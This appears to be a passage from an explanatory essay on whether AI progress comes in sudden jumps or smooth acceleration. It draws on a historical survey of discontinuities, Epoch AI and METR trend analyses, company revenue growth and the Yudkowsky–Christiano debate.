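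The survey offers only limited reassurance about AI because its method can miss large jumps. It found no jump of ten years or more from AlexNet, or in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. But if a technology grows fourfold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about a million, so an enormous advance could still fall below the threshold. The method also misses jumps like those in the lag model. If a measure grows fourfold a year, stalls for three years and then rises 64-fold, the new record is exactly on the old trend, and the survey would count it as a jump of zero years.

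The rate of progress may change after a jump. Fifteen trends in the survey had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the new superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

### A small step and a steeper slope

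Something similar has happened in AI since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of ability, judging each curve by how well it predicted results that were not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best description was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

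The jump from reasoning models was modest. On Epoch AI's main index, which combines many tests, the best score before them was 130, in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September. Models without reasoning were gaining 6 points a year, so the increase was a little over a year's progress in three months.

In the Epoch AI figures, reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year in a nearly straight line. Between o1's release in December 2024 and June 2026, no record-setting model beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months' progress at the new rate. This looks like inputs being induced quickly, although averaging many tests can hide jumps in particular skills.

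The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend. Developers were changing several things at once, including how much reinforcement learning they used.

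Progress has not sped up in every ability, either. The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts at writing code without outside tools, showed no change in pace, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

METR also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. This length used to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, which describes METR's 2026 update, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year.

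Revenue is a more direct test of the 2021 debate. Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on whether income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would grow smoothly or in jumps, but they couldn't find a fair way to define the bet. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. That is closer to the smooth growth Christiano expected than to a sudden jump. But he had guessed that income from Codex would only double each year after a quick start, so he seems to have predicted the smoothness of the growth better than its speed.

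None of this rules out the kind of jump Yudkowsky fears, because he expects it to come from a method nobody has found yet or a threshold nobody has reached. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. In the lag model, the absence of a bottleneck would mean rapid growth with few jumps. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and says it may have missed some.
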